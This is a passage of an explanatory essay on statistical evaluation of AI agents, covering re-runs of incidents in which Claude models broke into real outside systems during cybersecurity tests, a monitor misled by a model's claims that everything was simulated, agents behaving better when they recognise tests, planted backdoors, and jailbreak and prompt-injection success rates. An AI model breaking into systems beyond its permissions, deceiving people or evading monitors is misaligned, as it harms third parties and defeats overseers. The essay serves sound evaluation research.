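A chance of 5.5% per ten actions may sound as if the model would almost never stop, but that depends on how its decisions are related. If each block of ten actions gives a fresh and independent chance, the probability of stopping within 100 actions is

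1 − (1 − 0.055)^10 ≈ 43%.

On that assumption, the model would take about 180 further actions on average before stopping, and it could do a lot of damage in that time. At the other extreme, the model may decide within the first ten actions whether to stop, so that a continuation that hasn't stopped by then never will. Anthropic raises both possibilities and says it doesn't know which is more likely. In an intermediate case, one continuation in ten might have a 55% chance of stopping in each block of ten actions, while the other nine never stop. The average chance of stopping in the first ten actions would again be 5.5%.

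| How the chances are related | Stopped within 10 actions | Within 100 | Within 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5.5% | 43% | 94% |
| One continuation in ten can stop | 5.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Settled in the first ten actions | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |

The researchers cannot tell these apart with re-runs of only ten actions. They could with longer re-runs, but they would have to simulate the outside systems' responses for longer, which would give the simulation more time to go wrong.

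Re-running also showed which parts of the original run were typical. Before attacking anyone, the research model had spent a long time examining whether the internet it could reach was real, and had wrongly decided that this internet was a replica. When the researchers replayed this stretch, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time. Nobody could have known from the single transcript that this mistake was usual for the model and that stopping later was unusual.

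The July ranking of the three models only partly held up. Anthropic also tried eight other models at the point where the research model had stopped. Mythos 5 backed off less than 1% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did, so the research model was indeed slightly better than both. But Anthropic then tested an earlier point in the same run, where the model was about to attack systems neighbouring its target. From there, the research model almost never held back on its next turn, while the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did so about 85% of the time.

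### Why the models carried on

Anthropic had also written in July that the models attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of the exercise, and that the test set-up was more at fault than the models. This explanation relied heavily on what the models had written in their reasoning. If it was right, better evidence that a target was real should have made the models stop.

Stronger evidence that it was on the real internet mostly didn't change what Mythos 5 did. When the researchers strengthened that evidence just before the model committed to its plan, the share of re-runs in which it said it was, or might be, on the real internet rose from about 11% to 88%, but the rate of actions outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. When they added a line stating that the host was live and on the public internet, the model dropped its original route every time, though in 22%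 of re-runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Opus 4.7 had known that its target was a real company. It interacted with that company's system in about 69% of unmodified re-runs, and in 67% when the researchers added a record showing that the business had existed for years. A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and most of the remaining interactions were reading rather than tampering. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. A single transcript would hardly have revealed that the model's behaviour depended on permission, since the model raised the question of authorisation in only 1.5% of re-runs.

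A failing run is good evidence of what the agent did but much weaker evidence of why. Anthropic, for example, withdrew its July explanation of the incidents, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness, though its account of what happened is the same.

### From re-runs to a simulated replication

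Anthropic acknowledges that these experiments can't reproduce the original environment exactly, because another Claude model played the outside systems and the evidence was edited. It also notes that each continuation starts from a transcript in which the agent has already misbehaved, so the agent may simply be continuing that behavior. The researchers found direct evidence of this in Mythos 5, which stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the task's limits was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns followed the reminder.

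AI models also graded most of the results, and people could not check them all. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between conditions, where a grader's errors partly cancel, more than absolute rates. The 5.5% and the 43% calculated from it are absolute rates, so they are less reliable than the drop from 69% to 23% for Opus 4.7, which compares two conditions.

Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident from the beginning to see what models would do when the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. The researchers counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system or deceiving a person. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1.

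This confirms that the behaviour of Mythos 5 was not a one-off, and it suggests that the newer models are better. It gives little support to the idea that models improve steadily, since the rate was 21% for Opus 4.6, 22% for Opus 4.7, 39% for Opus 4.8 and 31% for Opus 5. The ranking also changed with the scenario. In a test of whether models try to break out of a restricted environment during ordinary programming work, Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the most likely to try, but its chart shows 59% for Mythos 5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.6. Mythos 5.1 never tried. In a simplified copy of an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out, none of the released models took part.

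Neither the 82% rate in the simulation nor the 30% rate for the forged receipt is a deployment rate. An automated auditor ran the simulation and tried to bring out bad behaviour, so the 82% is probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. Anthropic doesn't know how often real work involves an impossible task with unclear permissions. Using a simulation adds another problem, because in every run with severe harm, the model's output had correctly described the situation as fake in some way.

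Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to attack anything. Milder cases have occurred outside such tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude working around access restrictions and submitting a sensitive form on a real website, with minimal real-world impact. These cases also show only that such behaviour happens, not how often, because a list of cases doesn't include the total number of runs.

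METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate the Anthropic incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. It does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is about the OpenAI attack. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on a report Anthropic wrote in August. For now, the re-run figures come only from Anthropic, although it has released the Mythos 5 transcript so others can check that run.

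### Whether single cases are anecdotes

Some researchers distrust striking single cases. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals developers did not intend, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They argue that the ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes, attributed human traits to the animals too readily and lacked a strong theory, and that research on scheming risks the same mistakes.

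In the most famous anecdote, a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and then "bird". Enthusiasts thought she had invented a compound word, but sceptics pointed out that she could have been naming the water and the bird separately. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, whose own signing chimpanzee had raised hopes, later reviewed the video recordings and concluded that its teachers had largely prompted its signs.

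Washoe did make the two signs, and one accurate observation is enough to establish that. Finding out whether Washoe could invent words would take many more observations, with swans and with birds on dry land. In the same way, one reliable transcript establishes that the expense agent paid the wrong person, but not that it is gullible or ignores inconvenient evidence. The objection is therefore a good one against claims about what an agent is generally like, but not against the claim that a failure occurred.

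Anthropic's July account drew general conclusions from what a few agents did and said, which is the mistake Summerfield and colleagues describe. Its September account is better because it makes comparisons. For example, the researchers showed each piece of evidence from the Mythos 5 run, on its own, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems, but during the run the model clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

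Part of this gap comes from the method, since the researchers asked the copies a direct question but didn't ask the original. In 27% of its actions, the original didn't address the question. But in 72% it described the evidence as part of a simulation, which the difference in method doesn't easily explain. The comparison supports the claim that the model's reasoning was biased during this one run. Anthropic says its own researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

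### What fixing the failure buys

A company that finds a failure will usually try to fix it. If agent A from the earlier table fails on 10% of expense claims with misleading attachments, and these claims are 2% of the mail, a perfect fix would lower its deployment failure rate by 0.2 percentage points, from 0.3% to 0.1%, which is a large relative improvement. Agent B's main weakness is shared surnames, so the same fix would lower its 1.6% failure rate by only 0.02 points, while fixing the surname problem would lower it by 1.5 points.

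Software engineers have long argued about whether to hunt for failures or to test programs on the kind of inputs they will receive in use. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet, Littlewood and Strigini (1998) used probability models to compare how reliable each method leaves a program once programmers have fixed everything it found, rather than how many failures it finds. They constructed some cases in which hunting for failures leaves the program more reliable and others in which testing on typical inputs does.

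The two expense agents are such cases. The table compares the original hand-picked test, which includes no shared surnames, with 12 claims drawn at random from the mail. It assumes that the company fixes every failure it observes, and that each fix removes that whole kind of failure without causing new ones.

| | Expected fall in failure rate, 12 hand-picked claims | Expected fall, 12 random claims |
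|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.13 points | 0.006 points |
| Agent B | 0.002 points | 0.25 points |

For agent A, the hand-picked test is about 20 times as good, because the testers guessed its main weakness and would rarely have found it by chance. For agent B, the random claims are more than 100 times as good. They have only a 17% chance of exposing the surname problem, but the hand-picked claims have none. Testers who don't know which kind of agent they have can split their runs between the two methods.

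Real fixes are seldom perfect, so if the company adds an instruction to check the account number against the staff records, it has to test the instruction under realistic conditions. The experiment with Mythos 5 shows why. A reminder that worked 90% of the time immediately and 40% of the time three turns later would look much better in a short test than in a longer run. The company should also try other forged receipts, because the fix may have taught the agent to recognise only the one the testers found.

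The 0.2 points may also be too low an estimate of the fix's value. The calculation holds the mix of claims constant, but people who send forged receipts learn what works. If they discovered the weakness and misleading attachments rose from 2% of the mail to 20%, the fix would be worth 2 points. Failures also differ in how much harm they do. A single €50,000 payment to a fraudster is worse than a hundred small payments to the wrong colleague, who can be asked to return the money.

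## What a search that finds nothing shows

In the second version of the expense test, the agent gets all 12 tasks right. The testers didn't draw the claims at random, so this result puts no bound on the agent's failure rate. It may still be evidence that the agent has no serious weakness. That evidence is strong if these testers nearly always break an agent that has one, but weak if they would probably have missed it, however many hours they spent.

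Kaur uses two probabilities to calculate this. The first, q1, is the chance that a whole campaign finds a failure if the agent is unsafe. The second, q0, is the chance that it finds one if the agent is acceptable. The company has to define "unsafe" and "acceptable". It might accept an agent that pays the wrong person on one claim in 10,000, but not one that does so on one in 100. An acceptable agent then still fails occasionally, and a persistent forger may find one of those failures, so q0 is above zero.

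Suppose the same red-teamers test 1,000 unsafe agents and 1,000 acceptable ones, with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.1. They find nothing wrong with 100 of the unsafe agents and 900 of the acceptable ones. An agent with a clean result is therefore nine times as likely to be acceptable as unsafe, although the two were equally likely before the test. For any starting odds, Bayes' rule gives

odds of unsafe after a clean result = odds before × (1 − q1)/(1 − q0).

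The fraction on the right is called the likelihood ratio. Here it is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. But if the red-teamers also break 85% of the acceptable agents, the ratio is 0.1/0.15, or two thirds, and the same clean result shifts the odds only 1.5-fold.

| Chance of a find if unsafe, q1 | Chance of a find if acceptable, q0 | Shift towards acceptable | Chance that the agent is unsafe, if it was 50% before |
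|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9-fold | 10% |
| 50% | 10% | 1.8-fold | 36% |
| 90% | 85% | 1.5-fold | 40% |
| 10% | 1% | 1.1-fold | 48% |

Kaur's values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.85 are illustrative and don't describe any real team. They show why a team's success rate against weak agents isn't enough to judge how strong its clean results are as evidence. The pairs 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.9 and 0.85, have the same q1, but five independent clean campaigns with the second pair give a combined 7.6-fold shift, which is smaller than the shift from one clean campaign with the first.

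The ratio depends on how often the team finds nothing in acceptable agents compared with unsafe ones. If it missed only 1% of unsafe agents and broke 85% of acceptable ones, a clean result would multiply the odds that an agent is acceptable by 15. Testers can also lower q0, the share of acceptable agents they break, by narrowing the failure criterion, for example by counting only wrong payments that a forger could obtain within three tries.

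If the company only wants to know whether a particular failure can happen at all, q0 is the chance of a false alarm. That chance should be close to zero if someone checks each find, and the likelihood ratio is then about 1 − q1.

### How large a shift is enough

Kaur derives the necessary shift in the odds from how bad each mistake would be. If deploying an unsafe agent would be 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and the agent is equally likely beforehand to be unsafe or acceptable, the evidence has to shift the odds 100-fold. Three independent campaigns that each shift the odds ninefold are enough (9 × 9 × 9 = 729), but two are not (9 × 9 = 81). If each campaign shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5, it takes 12.

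Multiplying like this is valid only if the campaigns fail for unrelated reasons. Two teams that share no knowledge may still have the same blind spot. Suppose every team finds the weakness in 90% of unsafe agents, and no team finds it in the other 10% because nobody thinks of trying employees with the same surname. One clean campaign still shifts the odds ninefold. A second would bring the shift to 81-fold if its misses were unrelated to the first team's, but it misses exactly the same agents. Together the two campaigns shift the odds by 0.81/0.1, or 8.1-fold, which is slightly less than one campaign alone. A second team is more useful if it works differently from the first.

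### When a clean result outweighs a failure

Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, also compared a clean result with a single observed failure. For some questions about rates, the clean result is at least as strong as evidence, though people tend to assume that the failure is always stronger.

The comparison uses a fixed list of n = 520 prompts and asks whether the failure rate is p or half of p. If no prompt produces a failure, the likelihood ratio is

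[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^520.

If exactly one does, it is

2 × [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^519.

The 2 is there because a failure is twice as likely at the higher rate. The other 519 prompts passed, which favours the lower rate. The table gives the shift in the odds from these formulas.

| Rates compared | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 1.03-fold towards the lower rate | 1.9-fold towards the higher rate |
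| 0.1% or 0.05% | 1.3-fold towards the lower rate | 1.5-fold towards the higher rate |
| 0.2% or 0.1% | 1.7-fold towards the lower rate | 1.2-fold towards the higher rate |
| 1% or 0.5% | 14-fold towards the lower rate | 7-fold towards the lower rate |

The two results are equally strong evidence when p is about ln(2)/n, which is 0.133% for 520 prompts. Above that, the clean result is stronger evidence. Above about 0.27%, even the single failure favours the lower rate. For example, an agent that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so one failure is fewer than expected. At 1%, both results therefore favour the lower rate, and the clean result favours it more strongly.

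The comparison assumes that the prompts are independent draws, that the scoring rule is fixed and that the failure rate is one of two values, one twice the other. Hand-picked runs aren't independent draws. If they were, a clean result from 12 runs would outweigh one failure only for agents that fail very often, at a rate above about 6%. The comparison is also only about failure rates, and one genuine failure still proves that the agent can fail.

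A clean result is weak evidence about rare failures. Kaur calculates that 100,000 independent prompts without a failure cannot shift the odds by a factor of two if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. A search with a better chance of finding the failure is then more useful than a longer list of prompts.

### Measuring how good a search is

To judge how much their clean results show, testers need an estimate of q1. The direct way to get one is to use a positive control, a system they know has the failure. A full trial for the expense agent could go like this.

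1. Engineers build ten agents with a known weakness. They could train the model to accept new bank details whenever a receipt carries a note about them, or remove the instruction to check the staff records.
2. They confirm that each agent really has the weakness by giving it receipts that should trigger it.
3. They mix these agents with ten that the company considers acceptable, and don't tell the red-teamers which are which.
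4. The red-teamers run a complete campaign on each agent, with the hours, tools and failure criterion they would use on a real one.
5. The share of weak agents in which they find a failure estimates q1, and the share of acceptable agents in which they find one estimates q0.

If they find a failure in nine of the ten weak agents and one of the ten acceptable ones, they would estimate q1 at 0.9 and q0 at 0.1. But the 95% intervals run from about 55% to nearly 100% for q1 and from about 0% to 45% for q0. If the true values were at the low end for q1 and the high end for q0, a clean result would shift the odds only 1.25-fold. That combination is pessimistic, but twenty campaigns are a lot of work and still wouldn't rule it out.

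Another difficulty is that someone has to know that the acceptable agents are in fact acceptable. If nobody can measure q0, Kaur suggests using an upper limit for it, since this understates the value of a clean result rather than exaggerating it.

AI developers already build systems with planted faults, which they call model organisms. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that developers report whether their monitoring catches such models, and notes that Anthropic trains overt saboteurs and deceptive models for this purpose. Kaur complains that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their tests catch them.

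In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did publish rates for how often an investigator finds a hidden behaviour that is known to be there. They trained 56 chat models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy, and then trained the models not to admit it. An AI investigator (Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model) questioned each model repeatedly and ended each investigation with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. One of the guesses was right 35.5% of the time when the investigator used ordinary conversation, and 58% of the time when it had the best of the extra tools.

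The rates behind these averages vary widely by behaviour. In ordinary conversation, the investigator identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. If false alarms are negligible, a clean result would cut the odds of the animal welfare behaviour 16-fold and the odds of excessive deference only 1.4-fold. Giving the investigator transcripts from an automated auditing program raised its score on deference to 41 of 64 and lowered its score on animal welfare to 37. So a team has a different q1 for each kind of failure, and a new tool can raise one and lower another.

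### Whether planted failures are too easy

The usual objection to positive controls is that a planted failure may be easier to find than a real one. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that giving their models narrow extra training on one behaviour may leave clearer traces than a fault that emerges gradually from ordinary training. The method of planting also matters. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing, but only 22.2% of the time on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark with only one kind of planted model could give false confidence.

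If red-teamers find 90% of planted weaknesses, and q0, the chance of a finding when the weakness is absent, is 10%, then a clean result appears to shift the odds ninefold toward the weakness being absent. If they would find only 50% of real weaknesses, the shift is actually 1.8-fold. The error can also go the other way. An agent that mixes up employees with the same surname hasn't been trained to hide this, so the fault could be easier to find than a planted one.

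None of Anthropic's released models took part in a simplified copy of the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The scenario might have been one in which no model would attack, but Anthropic has a control that partly answers this objection. It also ran a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had trained to exploit flaws in how tasks are scored, and this variant attacked in 38% of runs. At that rate, ten runs would reveal the behaviour 99% of the time. Anthropic hadn't trained the variant to attack anyone, so the behaviour is closer to one that emerges by itself. Still, the control shows only that the scenario can expose a model that attacks often. A model that attacks in 1% of runs would have a 90% chance of not attacking in any of ten runs.

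People can plant only the failures they have imagined. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning that its models would break into real companies. Anthropic had never tested the models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted targets. A high score for finding planted failures would not have revealed that gap in the testing.

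An agent may also behave better when it recognises a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether Claude models would sabotage safety research at a simulated AI laboratory. They report initial evidence that a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 did not tend to do so. But the model could tell their tests from real use when asked, and they note that the tests might miss a model that sabotages research only when it is confident it won't be caught.

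Suppose an unsafe agent recognises the test with probability d and then behaves like an acceptable one. If the red-teamers would otherwise have q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.1, their real chance of finding a failure is

(1 − d) × 0.9 + d × 0.1.

If the agent recognises half of its tests, this chance is 50%, and a clean result shifts the odds by a factor of 1.8. If it recognises 90% of them, the chance is 18% and the factor is 1.1. The red-teamers would still score 90% on an ordinary planted agent, which fails whether or not it recognises the test.

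Testers can also plant this habit in an agent. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes models with hidden "backdoors", which behave harmfully only after a specific trigger, and suggests that outside parties could build model organisms to check a company's internal methods. An outsider could give the expense agent's testers an agent that pays forged claims only when the mailbox looks real. If the testers miss this behavior, they know they can learn little about agents of this kind from a clean result on their test.

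### Anthropic's search of its own transcripts

Anthropic's search for break-ins by Claude is a well-documented case in which a search found nothing more at first, but more was found later. The search started on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By July 24, it had identified the three incidents described earlier, which it published on July 30.

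The search missed an incident, although a reader might well have concluded that it had found them all. Anthropic had relied on AI agents for the search, and the agents missed a batch of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic's staff noticed this in August while collecting transcripts for METR's independent investigation. They scanned the missing batch and found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems.

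The July scan could not have found anything in the missing batch. Reading the 141,006 runs more carefully, or twice, wouldn't have helped.

Anthropic then searched a much larger set of roughly 481 million transcripts. The set included all of its Frontier Red Team's transcripts, many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, training runs and the logs of subordinate agents. Anthropic first scanned the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. This flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

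The scan could have missed an incident at any of three steps. The transcript might not have been among the 481 million, the first stage might not have flagged it, or Claude might have read it without recognizing the incident. If each step worked for 90% of the incidents that reached it, the scan would catch 73% of all incidents.

The four known incidents serve as positive controls that nobody had to plant. The scan caught four out of four, which sounds perfect, but four is a small number. If the scan catches each incident with probability s, independently of the others, it catches all four with probability s^4. Setting this equal to 5% gives

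s = 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 47%.

So the result shows only that the scan catches more than about 47% of such incidents, with 95% confidence. A scan that missed half of them would still have caught all four about 6% of the time.

How many more incidents there could be depends on s. If s is 47%, the scan would miss all of four further incidents 8% of the time and all of five 4% of the time, so finding none is good evidence against five or more. If s is 90%, it would miss both of two further incidents only 1% of the time.

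Even the 47% holds only if the four incidents are a fair test of the scan, and they may not be. Anthropic knew about all four before the second scan. If its engineers chose the warning signs with these incidents in mind, or adjusted the scan until it caught them, then the scan was almost certain to catch them, and its success gives no lower bound on how often it would catch others. Anthropic doesn't say whether they did this. All four incidents also happened in cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner, so the scan could be excellent at finding incidents like these but still often miss other kinds, such as an agent misusing a password during office work.

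Counting the seven runs instead of the four incidents would overstate the evidence. Catching seven out of seven would give a lower bound of 65% on the scan's detection rate, but four of the runs were of the same exercise and attacked the same company, so a scan that catches one will probably catch the others.

An AI reviewer can have a blind spot. When Anthropic ran one of its regular monitoring systems on the incidents, it flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript. The model's repeated statements that everything was simulated had misled the monitor. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The scan used a different reviewer, which did find the Mythos 5 incident, but it could have missed an equally misleading transcript elsewhere.

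Anthropic's conclusion also applies only to the transcripts it searched. Its assessment doesn't cover a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Mythos 5.

Anthropic could learn more about its scan by having someone outside the scanning team write realistic transcripts of different kinds of break-in and hide them among the real ones. If the scan caught all 29 of 29 hidden transcripts, the lower bound on its catch rate for incidents like these would be 90%, and if it caught 59 of 59, the bound would be 95%. The objections to planted failures would still apply, but the scan's designers wouldn't have seen these transcripts, which would also be more varied than four similar incidents.

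Reading a random sample would be a poor substitute. If reviewers read 3,000 of the roughly 472 million unflagged transcripts and found no incident, the upper bound on the incident rate would be 0.1% by the rule of three. That would still allow for about 470,000 incidents.

### Estimating what is still unseen

Positive controls measure how well testers find known failures. The Good–Turing method instead uses the test results to estimate how likely the next test is to reveal a new kind of failure. Alan Turing developed the method during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

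Suppose the testers run the expense agent on 60 claims drawn at random and it fails on 11. They sort the failures into seven kinds. Two kinds, such as mixing up surnames, occurred three times each, and the other five occurred once each. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests:

5/60 ≈ 8.3%.

To see why this works, set one of the 60 runs aside and ask whether its failure would be new to someone who had seen only the other 59. For five of the runs, the answer is yes. The next run is drawn in the same way, so it should show something new about as often. In symbols, if a run shows failure kind i with probability p_i, the expected value of the estimate after n tests is

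Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1),

which is the chance that a run shows a kind that n − 1 other runs did not.

The estimate is rough when there are few tests. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, cites a proof that its mean squared error is below 1/n for n tests. For 60 tests, that guarantees only that the typical error is below 13 percentage points, a limit larger than the 8.3% estimate.

When a search finds no failures, no kind of failure has been seen exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next run will show a new kind is zero, which is far too optimistic. Böhme, who studies software testing, avoids this by counting all kinds of behaviour, not just failures. He used a fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of semi-random inputs to other software, to test a library that reads image files. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the library had not crashed, but 447 of the paths that the inputs had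 taken through its code had occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore 447 in 63.6 million, or about seven in a million. A crash would be a kind of behaviour not yet seen, so its estimated chance could be no higher. After 24 hours, this estimate was below one in a million.

The expense agent's testers could do the same with 60 clean runs by sorting them by which tools the agent used and in what order. If five sequences occurred only once, the estimate would again be 8.3%. At this size, however, the rule of three works better. For 60 clean random runs, it gives an upper bound of about 5% without any sorting.

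Böhme's estimates cover only inputs that the fuzzer can produce and errors that the checking software can recognise. He compares this to ecologists who trap insects with a lamp and never see the species that light doesn't attract. If the expense agent's grader checks only who received the money, no estimate will include times when the agent read somebody else's mail.

### Why a search that learns biases the estimate

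The Good–Turing estimate assumes that every test comes from the same distribution, and red-teamers who learn from their attempts break this assumption. Many fuzzers also break it, because they keep any input that reached new code and make further inputs from it, which raises their chance of reaching nearby code. Five hours into Böhme's experiment, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000. Then the fuzzer found a way into new parts of the program, and the estimated total later rose to about 5,400.

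Böhme expected the bias to fade in long campaigns, as discoveries became rarer. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the usual estimators substantially understate the risk in fuzzing that learns from feedback, because the chance of finding a given error rises during the campaign. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks low enough might have needed to run the campaign orders of magnitude longer.

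A red-teamer who spends 55 attempts on clumsy forgeries and then discovers that the agent trusts handwritten notes is in the same position. The estimate averages over all the attempts, most of them made before the discovery, but the red-teamer will use the discovery in the next attempt. Confirming failures also distorts the count. If the red-teamer repeats every new failure once, no kind of failure will have occurred exactly once, and the estimate will be zero even if every second attempt finds something new.

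The estimate can also be too high, because a single test can reveal many new things at once. In an invented example from Lee and Böhme (2025), *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, one unusual input reaches about a thousand new pieces of code, and the estimated "probability" of a discovery jumps to 10.21. They instead count the tests that contain something seen only once, which gives 3 in 100. For the expense agent, if the five kinds of failure seen once were all found in just two runs, the better estimate would be 2/60, or 3.3%.

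Testers can adapt their choice of tasks as they go without losing the guarantee if they choose at random with known probabilities. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper bound on the chance of a new kind of failure that stays valid even if testers look at it after every run and stop when they like. Testers also need to know how likely each task is to come up in real use, and every task that could come up needs some chance of being tested. Each new failure is then weighted by its task's probability in real use divided by its probability of being chosen for the test.

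The bound needs a lot of data. Li and colleagues tried it on records of about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. Sampling these sessions at random, they needed 3,045 on average before they could say with 95% confidence that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. Using a cheaper AI grader for most of the labeling cut the number of sessions that needed a trustworthy label to 896, but they then had to run 8,943 sessions to make up for the grader's mistakes.

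## Claims that an agent is robust

Li and colleagues' bound assumes that tasks arrive at random from real use. Forgers instead choose the receipt they think most likely to work, and if it fails they can send another.

An agent is robust if even the best attack open to such people rarely succeeds. A claim of robustness therefore has to state the attackers' access, meaning what they can see and change, and their attempt budget, meaning how many tries they get. If S(A, k) is the set of strategies open to an attacker with access A and k attempts, an agent is robust to level ε when

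max P(strategy s succeeds at least once) ≤ ε, taken over all s in S(A, k).

The attack success rates that developers publish are usually averages over the attempts testers happened to make, and an average can be far below this maximum. Suppose 100 testers each send the expense agent one forged receipt. Ninety-seven receipts fail, and three use a trick that always works. The attack success rate is 3%, but a forger who knows the trick succeeds every time. Without those three testers, the rate for the same agent would have been 0%. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* says the company makes its automated attacks as strong as possible because weak ones reveal little about how susceptible a system is.

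### One try against the best of many

Success rates also differ in what they count. *Comparison requires valid measurement* points out that the usual rate is the share of attack goals, such as getting help with a phishing website, that the attackers achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. A one-shot rate allows one try at each goal, while a best-of-k rate allows k tries and counts the goal as achieved if any of them works.

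Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that mixed the two. Huang and colleagues got harmful answers from a chat model by varying the settings that control how randomly it picks words. They reported success on 89% of goals, against 31% for an established method that adds an optimised string of characters to the request. But they collected 392 responses per goal with their own method, eight from each of 49 settings, and kept the one that looked most harmful. With the established method, they collected one. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 98% (1 − 0.99^392). The established method goes through 500 candidate strings for each goal, so a fairer comparison would have tried 392 of those.

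Chouldechova and colleagues then took 49 responses at each randomness setting. The one-shot rate stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings, while the best-of-49 rate rose with randomness. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many goals and raised it for others from almost zero to slightly above zero. The average barely changed, but a goal with a small chance of success on one try has a much larger chance of succeeding at least once in 49.

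Chouldechova and colleagues also tried the simplest attack, which is to ask for the harmful thing outright and keep asking. They used 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had written to compare 17 jailbreaks, which are methods for getting round a model's refusals. Chu and colleagues had reported a 31% success rate on a small Llama 2 model when each request was tried once. Chouldechova and colleagues reached 83% with 50 tries per request and the model's sampling set to be very random. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had scored 88% with about 50 tries, and most of the others had scored below 60%.

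The two teams used different graders, so the 83% and the 88% aren't strictly comparable. The requests also include the ten political prompts described earlier, most of which are questionable. Still, the result makes it doubtful that the sophisticated jailbreaks were much better than persistence.

Llama 2 is a family of chat models from 2023, so these percentages don't apply to current agents. The counting problem still affects any system that can respond differently to the same attempt.

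### What 3% per attempt means over 25 attempts

Suppose a developer reports that 3% of attacks on an agent succeed. If every attempt has an independent 3% chance, an attacker with 25 attempts has a

1 − 0.97^25 ≈ 53%

chance of succeeding at least once. But the agent may always fail in 3% of scenarios and never fail in the rest. An attacker who faces a random scenario then has a 3% chance, however many attempts the budget allows.

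| Where the 3% comes from | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 25 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario fails 3% of the time | 3% | 26% | 53% | 95% |
| One scenario in ten fails 30% of the time, the others never | 3% | 9.7% | 10% | 10% |
| 3% of scenarios always fail, the others never | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

If repeated attempts in a scenario are independent, any other pattern with the same average gives a result between the first row and the last. Uneven weaknesses can only lower the chance of at least one success, because the extra attempts go to scenarios that have already been broken or can't be broken. An attacker who learns from failures can have a higher chance of success than the first row shows.

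A single average success rate gives only a rough idea of how likely repeated attacks are to succeed. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, 3.77% of indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on average in OpenAI's tests. That average is compatible with anything from a 3.8% to a 62% chance that at least one of 25 independent attempts succeeds. To narrow the range, readers need the number of attempts and successes in each scenario.

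Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, includes a prompt injection test with 14 scenarios in which the agent operates a computer through its screen. The attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario. Two of the 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, in two different scenarios. Five succeeded on Claude Opus 5, all in the same scenario. Fewer attempts succeeded on Fable 5.1, but they were spread over more scenarios. Anthropic considers the difference in attempts indistinguishable from noise.

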